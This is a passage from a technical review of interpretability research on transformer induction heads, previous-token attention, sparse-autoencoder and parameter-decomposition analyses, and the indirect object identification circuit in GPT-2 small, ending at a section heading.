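A score describes what a head does but doesn't show that this behaviour is what makes the head useful. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tested this in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood replaced each head's attention in two-layer models with an idealised version and measured how much of the damage from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. By this strict standard, the first step of the 2021 account was nearly complete, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution was still not captured after the two-token matches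 were added.

### The larger claim about in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they can draw on what came before. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability, which is in-context learning in a broad sense, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They proposed that induction heads, including ones that match loosely, might produce most of it in models of every size.

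They studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, showed neither change. The team then altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token:

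k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

with s a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This gives the model the work of the previous-token head for free. One-layer models with the alteration did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it sooner. Ablation also showed that nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its large models, and rated its evidence there as correlational.

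Later work supported the wide claim less well than the copying claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads on few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives ten examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, and then a new case. A function-vector head is one whose average output on a task helps the model answer correctly even when the answers in the examples have been shuffled, so the output seems to encode the task.

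Yin and Steinhardt found that in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads. The two groups hardly overlap, but their scores correlate, and a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% of all heads. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations without removing the top-scoring heads of the other kind. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

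Sparing heads that do both jobs attributes their whole contribution to the function vector by assumption. But removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still greatly reduced performance. On the loss-difference measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads instead mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. The disagreement between the two studies is mostly about what "in-context learning" should mean, and neither result is evidence against the induction circuit. Induction heads help models exploit repetition in long texts, but they are not the main mechanism by which larger models learn a task from examples.

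### Induction features in attention outputs

All the evidence so far treats the head as the unit. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, dropped that assumption. Each head in a layer produces a vector, the attention-weighted sum of its values, before a final matrix maps it into the residual stream. They joined these vectors from all the heads in a layer end to end and trained an SAE on the result. A feature can then draw on several heads at once. Its direction dᵢ falls into slices, one for each head, and the share of head k in feature i is

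h(i, k) = ‖dᵢ,ₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢ,ⱼ‖

where dᵢ,ₖ is the slice that belongs to head k.

This produced induction features in several models. One, from a two-layer model, fires when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier in the text. For example, it fires on "black" if "blackboard" has already appeared. Kissane and colleagues looked for counterexamples to this interpretation. The feature did not fire on a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board" without any repetition. It did fire when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that fit the pattern but did not activate the feature, often because the context more strongly supported a different continuation.

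They found hundreds of such features, each for a different next token. This seems to differ from the 2021 account, in which one head applies the same rule whatever A and B are, but the difference may come from the method. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that dictionaries of this kind give each feature a single output direction, so they have to split a behaviour that copies many different tokens into many features. An SAE splits the loop of curve orientations into many features for much the same reason. A feature for "board" is a real regularity in the layer's output, but the number of such features is weak evidence of how many mechanisms produce them.

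The method also revealed a difference between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, that had looked redundant. The ten features with the largest share in head 5.1 mostly required a match of two or more tokens, as in "ABC … AB" followed by C. Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the SAE. On random sequences, the induction score of head 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once at least two preceding tokens matched, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one. In real text, they replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only one token still matched. Attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

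This distinction came from studying SAE features, but the evidence for it is attention scores and results on altered text, which would remain valid even if the SAE features were worthless. The distinction refines the 2021 account without contradicting it, since that account already included some induction heads that match further back.

Kissane and colleagues went on to inspect the top ten features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They recognised familiar kinds, among them induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that detect duplicate tokens. For only 14 heads were all ten features closely related, from which they estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. They confirmed one case by ablation: head 10.2 had the largest effect of any head in its layer both on copying digits from earlier in a text and on completing web addresses. (The same SAEs also clarified how GPT-2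 small selects names, a circuit with a section of its own.)

The method does not justify the words "at least". The estimate depends on human judgement of whether ten features belong together, and the paper acknowledges that the inspection may have missed some heads with a single role. If a common theme was too abstract to notice, the true proportion would be lower. The finding that many heads have several roles is much better supported than the figure.

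### Why the model attends to "Sally"

SAEs on attention outputs show what heads write but not why they attended where they did. The first attribution graphs had the same gap. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph contained a strong edge from features on the word "Sally" to the output "Sally", which showed only that the model attended to the right word. The graph did not include the matching step, the more distinctive half of the 2021 circuit.

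Kamath and colleagues recovered it with QK attributions, their name for the pairwise expansion of the attention score. To decide which heads to examine, they also computed how much each head carries of the connection between a source feature s and a target feature t:

contribution of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) · A_h(p_t, p_s)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the two features, v_s and v_t are their directions, W_O and W_V are the matrices of head h, and A_h is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. A head contributes if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. For this prompt, a small set of heads turned "Sally" features at the first mention of the name into features for saying "Sally" at the second "Aunt".

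These heads' scores reflected two kinds of interaction, one favouring any name and the other specifically favouring names of aunts and uncles. To test the second, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads that contributed most, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads' QK circuits read them. The OV circuits still received the original features, so the word remained available to copy. When they removed these features from the QK inputs, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

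This intervention separates matching from copying more cleanly than most. The researchers suspect they had to steer so many heads because heads in later layers compensate, starting to attend to "Sally" when other heads stop. Consistent with this, when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

The earlier step also appeared. Between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally", most connections led from an "Aunt" feature to a feature meaning "last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carried nearly all of the strongest ones, as the 2021 account predicted. But the heads seem to choose the previous token partly by its content, because first-name features at the query interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key. They may also rely on position, whose influence Kamath and colleagues left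 for later work.

The steering test alone doesn't establish token matching. A head that attends to the names of aunts and uncles in general would attend equally to "Uncle Bob", and the prompt mentions only one relative. A better test would include both "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Bob" and steer only the "last token was Aunt" feature. If the model then began to confuse the two names, that would show that the information added by the previous-token step determines which name the head attends to.

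A second prompt goes some way towards this. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after Mary" features at the key, which is literal token matching. Separately, aunt-or-uncle features at the query interact with aunt-or-uncle features at the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, are weak:

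| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| Name of aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

A single direction of comparison could not produce this arrangement. Each entry would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so if two entries on the diagonal were strong, at least one entry off the diagonal would be too. The heads therefore make at least two independent comparisons and add the results. Kamath and colleagues found several more, including a general preference for names whatever the query contains, so token matching is one of several comparisons in this model.

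### Rhymes and whole words

Olsson and colleagues had already seen induction heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that matched repeated random tokens well (prefix-matching score of 0.85) also attended to the corresponding word when a text continued in another language. They guessed that such heads apply the original mechanism to more abstract features, but could not check this.

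HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's behaviour over ordinary text, made this guess testable. Luger and colleagues ranked the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku by induction score and found that the early ones often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely, for example across antonyms or from "aunt" to "uncle". One head matches rhymes: in a poem with a line that ends in "dream", it attends from a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam", so this can't be literal induction.

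A literal induction head would pair "current token is X" at the query with "token after X" at the key. The rhyme head used sounds in place of tokens, and its strongest pair was an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit worked as it does in literal induction, with a feature for "current token is a line break" leading to a feature for producing a line break. The head predicts that the line will end after the rhyming word, as the earlier line did.

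This is the best evidence that the matching half can change while the copying half stays fixed, though it comes from decomposing the head's scores and outputs, not from an intervention like the one on "Sally". The pattern may also not hold for every loose form of induction. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described had a copying score of only 0.20. A head that attends to a French word to predict its English equivalent can't just promote the French word, so either its OV circuit or a later layer must convert it to English.

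Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy units larger than a token. A tokeniser may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave models a run of random tokens followed by such a word, then repeated the run and stopped at "w". They took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w" and patched it into a prompt whose first half contained other tokens. If the patch made "ax" more likely, the head had carried information about more than the next token. They called heads that scored high on this test "concept induction heads". They identified "token induction heads" with a parallel test that used random tokens and measured only the next one.

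The two rankings had little in common. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads to its last, where other research suggests that models gather the meaning of a word. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the top concept heads made the model worse at lists of translations, synonyms and antonyms but left verbatim copying intact. Ablating the token heads ruined its copying of nonsense but not its performance on tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head is enough. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for removing token heads from a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

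With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. The concept heads therefore copy something close to a word's meaning, independent of language.

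Token heads and concept heads partly overlap. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b is the third strongest token head but also attends to the ends of words, so Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads copy the next "thing", whatever its size. In one model, some concept heads copied tokens earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt similarly found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. At least in some models, such heads may start out by doing token induction.

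### Which parts of the 2021 account stand

The original account included heads devoted to induction, which are inactive when there is no match. This part of the account has held up least well. Alongside the estimate for GPT-2 small, Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line length. The same head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. The researchers also warn against mistaking one general role for several. A head known for answering multiple-choice questions appeared to have many jobs, until they noticed that it always copied content the model had marked as relevant. They now think it probably has one role, which is more general than its name suggests.

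Induction is also spread across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a kind of transcoder for attention layers in which each feature moves information through its own weighted mixture of heads. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, so those heads were still the right place to look. But when they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. They present this as preliminary evidence that some attention features exist only across several heads. About a year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. Finding many heads that each perform induction and compensate for one another would show only redundancy.

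Token matching is harder to judge because the usual definition of an induction head guarantees it. That definition scores heads on random tokens, which have no patterns of sound or meaning, so a head can score well only by matching tokens. The score doesn't measure what else the head matches in ordinary text, and a head that matches only sounds or meanings may score poorly. The evidence from Haiku suggests that exact tokens are one kind of feature the matching step can use, and that the 2021 model, with two layers and no MLPs, had few others available.

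The description of induction as matching followed by copying has held up best, but it is so loose that it would be hard to refute. Nearly every attention head selects a position by some comparison and then moves something from it. The multiple-choice head does this too, but that isn't enough to make it an induction head. Induction is distinctive because of a shift: the head compares the present context with what came before a candidate position, then copies what is at that position. The features "last token was Aunt", "token after Mary" and "line break after an 'ee' sound" all have this form. Concept heads also fit, with a shift of one word instead of one token, although Feucht and colleagues traced where those heads attend, not which features make them attend there.

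The causal-relational pattern has therefore survived in a more general form than the original work could demonstrate, though the exact mechanism varies. GPT-2's alternative mechanism performs the shift at the query instead of the key, and in Haiku the evidence for the earlier step comes from attributions on a single prompt. All of these methods start from activations on chosen texts, whereas parameter decomposition starts from the weights, so it is a more independent test of whether the previous-token step and the matching step are separate parts.

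## Induction and previous-token attention in parameter decomposition

So far, researchers have used parameter decomposition to recover both steps of induction only in a toy model. In a small language model, they have found the previous-token step, but it does not correspond to a single attention head.

### Splitting a matrix into removable parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

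W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent that reads one direction of its input, V_c, and writes along one direction, U_c, so on an input x it contributes U_c (V_c · x). The term Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations that use features in superposition. The subcomponents and Δ sum exactly to the original matrix, whereas a transcoder replaces a layer with a function of a different form.

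Infinitely many sums equal any given matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. Braun and colleagues train a second network that gives every subcomponent a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each token position. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing it should not change the model's output. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

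m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may be fully present, partly present or absent.

The main training objective is to keep the masked model's output close to the original model's for any value of r. A penalty on total importance keeps the number of important subcomponents low on each input. Another penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important, which favours splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. The subcomponents are pieces of the weights, but the network that assigns importance takes the model's activations on training text as input, so the data help determine which pieces the method finds.

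Unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose two subcomponents change a token's score by +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes all the unimportant subcomponents together could classify both as unimportant. Removing just one changes the score by 3, so the stricter rule classifies both as important. This seems right because the model's output depends on each.

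### What adversarial ablation adds

An earlier version, stochastic parameter decomposition, draws r at random, which can miss a dependence spread over many subcomponents. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change a score by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. With r drawn uniformly, their total effect is typically about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping only the 50 that raise the score raises it by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore add an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r to make the masked model's output as wrong as possible. Training then improves the decomposition on those values of r.

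An adversary can also be too strict. The 100 small effects might be just interference between circuits in superposition, in which case the model hardly uses those subcomponents on this input. Braun and colleagues evaluate a decomposition by making the adversary use the same r for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in one text.

One of their examples shows how much the adversary matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They first searched without random or adversarial masks for a small set of subcomponents that still makes this prediction, and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. These formed two understandable pathways, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and one from the verb "lost" to an object pronoun. But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents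 to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

The six subcomponents beat the full model because the search had discarded computation that favours other answers. Braun and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the circuits literature, since most methods test a subset by removing everything else in one fixed way. If they are right, an old circuit and a new one could match partly because both omit the same opposing computation.

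### A toy model that had to learn induction

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic version to a transformer with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each input had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128 except for a special marker, s, which appeared once at a random position and again at the end. The model had to output m, the token that followed the first s.

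The task can hardly be solved without induction. The first layer has to pass a signal from s to m, and the second has to attend from the final s to m and copy m. Finding the circuit in this model therefore does not show that models tend to learn it. The experiment tests whether the decomposition can recover a known circuit from the weights.

Christensen and Smith first had to change how the method assigns importance. The earlier version considered each position separately, so it gave a repeated word the same importance each time, even if only one occurrence mattered. They added a small attention layer to the importance function so that it could use context. Each of the model's matrices started with 100 possible subcomponents, and training left very few in use:

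| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they matter most |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer query (Q0) | 1 | m |
| First-layer key (K0) | 1 | first s |
| First-layer value (V0) | 1 | first s |
| Second-layer query (Q1) | 1 | final s |
| Second-layer key (K1) | 1 | m |
| Second-layer value (V1) | 11 | m, about five at a time |

This is the expected circuit. V1 probably needs more subcomponents because it carries the identity of m, and the model has to distinguish 128 possible tokens at the final position.

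The first head uses position to attend to the previous token. K0 aligns the key at each position with the positional encoding of the next position, so a query from that next position matches the key. When Christensen and Smith removed the positional encoding from the query at m but left it in the key at s, attention from m to s fell from 1.0 to 0.094.

The decomposition reproduced the model's output almost perfectly but not all of its attention. The attention patterns diverged by 0.002 in the second layer and by 0.385 in the first. One possible reason is that training scored only the final token, so the decomposition didn't have to reproduce first-layer attention at positions that had no bearing on the answer. A head with no active query subcomponent spreads its attention evenly, which would be harmless at those positions, but it is impossible to tell from an average over positions whether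 this accounts for the whole gap. Christensen and Smith did not test the decomposition against adversarial ablation.

The circuit is also simpler than ordinary induction. Its first head only has to pass on the fact that s came before, so a single V0 subcomponent is enough. An ordinary induction head has to distinguish thousands of possible previous tokens and check whether the right one matches the current token. One subcomponent in each of Q1 and K1 could not do that, because their score is the product of one number from the query and one from the key, which is largest when both numbers are large, not when they are equal. The toy model therefore marks, finds and copies, but does not do general token matching. Because each layer has only one head, the two steps had to be in different heads.

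### One query-key pair in several heads

Braun and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary text. It has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, just under 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position.

By the usual test, this model has a standard previous-token head. Head 1 in layer 1 (L1H1, counting from zero) gives the previous token about 60% of its attention. But several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token, and head scores can't show whether they do so for the same reason.

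The decomposition can, because it splits each attention score into one term for every pair of query and key subcomponents. For head h and a distance of τ tokens,

score = Σ_{c,c′} (V_c · x_q) (U_cʰᵀ R_τ U_c′ʰ) (V_c′ · x_k)

Here c is a query subcomponent, c′ is a key subcomponent, and R_τ is the rotation this model uses to encode distance. The first and last factors depend on the text at the two positions, while the weights determine the middle factor for each head and distance. Kamath and colleagues expanded attention scores in a similar way for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but used features of the activations instead of pieces of the weights.

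Layer 1 uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. The largest of each, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Because both are nearly always in use, their joint effect on attention depends mainly on the distance between tokens. In L1H1 and in other heads, this effect is strongest for the most recent tokens and weak or negative further back.

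Braun and colleagues then removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others made no distinguishable difference.

Removing 316 disables more than previous-token attention, because 316 also works with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Subcomponent 119 is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. On individual prompts, subtracting only the 316–329 term from the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens across the heads, which is better evidence that this pair is responsible for previous-token attention.

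It is less clear that the pair is a single mechanism outside the decomposition. Suppose six heads each need a constant contribution to their queries, and all read it from the same direction. Six separate subcomponents would count as six important parts at every token. Their sum is also a rank-one matrix and counts as one part, so merging them lowers the penalty even if the heads are otherwise unrelated. But merging works only if the heads read from the same direction, so the merged subcomponent still reflects a property of the weights.

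Parameter decomposition can also find subcomponents concentrated in a few heads. Query subcomponent 308, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", has nearly all its weight in L1H3 and L1H5. It is active on most of these verbs but is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", when a suitable key is available. The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

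L1H1 was therefore a reasonable place to look for previous-token attention, but it isn't the unit that performs it. The role is also slightly broader than first described, with attention to recent tokens and a strong preference for the nearest, rather than attention to the previous token alone. As in the toy model, attention depends mainly on position. Kamath and colleagues found that content also mattered in Haiku, which is compatible with this result if other query-key pairs add content-based preferences.

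### What the heads carry forward

Several heads that attend to the same token could copy the same information or different information. To find out, Braun and colleagues compared the directions that different heads' OV circuits read from and write to. If W is the OV matrix of a head, M = WᵀW describes what it reads and M = WWᵀ what it writes. The overlap between heads a and b is

S(M_a, M_b) = ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

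which is 1 for identical matrices and 0 when the heads use entirely separate directions. Unrelated heads score above zero, because each can use 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and some overlap arises by chance. For random matrices of this size, the expected score is about 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.14. The main comparison also gave more weight to directions in which real activations vary, with a simulated baseline to match.

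Five of the six heads in layer 1 seemed to take part in previous-token attention. Their overlap was close to chance, or slightly below it in what they read and slightly above it in what they wrote, so they seem to copy mostly different information about recent tokens. Braun and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer move more information than one head could. Together, five heads could in principle read up to 640 dimensions.

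They describe the evidence as weak. Heads that developed independently would also be expected to overlap at the level of chance, so the result counts against redundancy but doesn't show an organised division of labour. For induction, if each head carries part of the previous token's identity, ablating L1H1 removes only that part, and a later matching step may be able to work with what remains.

### Two attention steps in series

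The circuits that Braun and colleagues traced from input to output concern pronouns and closing brackets, not induction. The bracket circuit is the most like induction, because one attention layer changes where another attends. On the prompt "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Layer 1 moves information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through the general previous-token pair and partly through the pair that attends to boundaries. In layer 2, that information helps activate a query for closing brackets, which matches keys for opening brackets at "<".

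Predicting ">" depends on both layers. Removing the layer 1 attention output subcomponents at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, and removing those in layer 2 lowered it to 0.02. After the layer 2 removal, the model still predicted some kind of bracket, and the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. Layer 2 therefore seems to supply much of the information about which bracket is open.

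This circuit composes two attention steps to find an opening bracket and predict the corresponding closing bracket. It lacks the shift that defines induction, since it doesn't copy what followed an earlier match. Its first step changes the second step's query, whereas the first step in the standard induction circuit changes the second step's key.

The method used to group subcomponents would probably miss an induction circuit, because it combines subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the induction head's query operates at the second "Aunt" and its key at the first "Sally", so the two may never be important at the same position. Braun and colleagues give induction heads as an example of this limitation. They also had not yet studied how subcomponents interact across attention layers in general, so the absence of an induction circuit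 from their results is not evidence that the model lacks one.

To test whether induction depends on one layer 1 head or several, researchers could run the model on repeated random tokens, find the later heads that match them, and subtract the 316–329 term from one layer 1 head at a time. If matching fails only when the term is removed from L1H1, the original head is still the right unit for induction, even though previous-token attention is more widely spread. If removing the term from any one of the heads weakens matching a little, the first step of induction is distributed too.

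### Where the decomposition stops being faithful

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above zero raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test reveals a more serious weakness. The longer the adversary searches for harmful ways to mask supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the further the output diverges from the original's:

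| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a very large effect. Part of this effect may come from the adversary exploiting interference, and Braun and colleagues have not settled how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

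The previous-token result is less exposed to this problem than a claim about a complete circuit would be. It rests on removing a subcomponent already labelled important and measuring a large change in attention. The claim that no other query subcomponent contributes is weaker, because Braun and colleagues removed the others one at a time, which would not reveal subcomponents that matter only in combination.

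### Why the number of live subcomponents stays flat

Larger dictionaries often yield more features, as with the loop of curve orientations. Braun and colleagues tested whether parameter decomposition behaves the same way by varying the number of available subcomponents from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The earlier figure of nearly 10,000 used a different threshold. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed roughly constant. In transcoders trained on the same model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

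The difference arises because parameter decomposition requires unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. Suppose a model has one piece of weight that adds 1 to some score, and a decomposition replaces it with ten copies, each labelled important on a different set of inputs. If only the important copy is present, it adds the correct amount. But all ten copies read much the same direction, so if the other nine are left half present, the total added is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, an error that training penalises. A transcoder's inactive features are zero, and its training doesn't test what would happen if they were partly on.

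Braun and colleagues also looked for splitting directly, by counting how many units in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one. The share was 57% for transcoders with one dictionary per layer and 2.7% for parameter decomposition. This comparison is less convincing than the flat count, because a close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions, and separate parameter decompositions resemble each other so little that many subcomponents probably have no match at all.

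Parameter decomposition runs with different random seeds find subcomponents that match only weakly. For each subcomponent, Braun and colleagues found the most similar one in another run and averaged the similarities. The average was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28. This lower figure is expected from the other two, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions, and 0.48 × 0.52 is about 0.25. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 with one dictionary per layer and 0.61 across layers. When they were trained on the model's final output, as parameter decomposition is, their scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

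A stable count shows that the number of parts isn't simply a result of the dictionary's size, which is an advantage over transcoders, but it doesn't show that the method has found the network's real units. The count still depends on other choices. For example, a weaker penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several jobs. Braun and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms.

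Particular results could be stable even if most subcomponents are not. Braun and colleagues trained five decompositions with different seeds. The previous-token result would not depend on the other subcomponents matching if each decomposition contained a query-key pair that was nearly always active, favoured recent tokens and worked across the same heads.

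## The indirect object identification circuit: from heads to sparse features

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call this task indirect object identification. One simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model's attention heads do something equivalent.

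Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts with varying names, places and objects, and was positive in 99.3% of them. The prompts introduced the two names in either order. The example above puts Mary first, while "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" puts John first, and the answer is still "Mary".

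### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of the model's 144 attention heads to the circuit:

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | What the class passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | "John", to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" to first "John" | that John is a repeat, and where he first appeared |
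| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" to "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" to second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" to "Mary" | "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" to "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | varied | "Mary", mainly when the name movers are missing |

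They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. The altered prompts kept the same template but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Patching each head's direct contribution to the logits identified the three name movers, whose attention to "Mary" averaged 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix. The original name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

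The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Patching into the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads, and replacing the contributions of all four moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output depends on the position of the first, so some earlier head must supply that information. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

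The induction heads attend to "went", as the standard account of induction predicts. But the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" is, not as a prediction that "went" comes next. So the same components can have different effects in different circuits.

The evidence for what the main heads do is stronger than the evidence that the circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, its 26 heads still produced 87% of the logit difference. However, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came at least as close to the full model, so this test can't show which heads belong in the circuit. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit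 and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. They left the MLP layers largely unexplained.

The account also led to a correct prediction about new prompts. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it err more often. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

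### The position signal

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", wherever it occurs, or to avoid a particular place in the text, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that reversed one signal, both or neither, or that used unrelated names. A simple sum fitted the results, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

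logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. S_tok uses the same values for the name signal, plus 0 for an unrelated name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it there caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while altering the names there caused less than 8%.

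Wang and colleagues said they had no complete answer to what "position" meant. Patching from prompts with longer openings hardly changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal is not the absolute position of the first "John". They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

The researchers reversed the position signal by swapping Mary and the first John, but this could not show what the signal was. The swap changes the distance between the two Johns, the order of the names and which name follows "and", and any of these three could have been the signal.

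### Dictionaries built from labels

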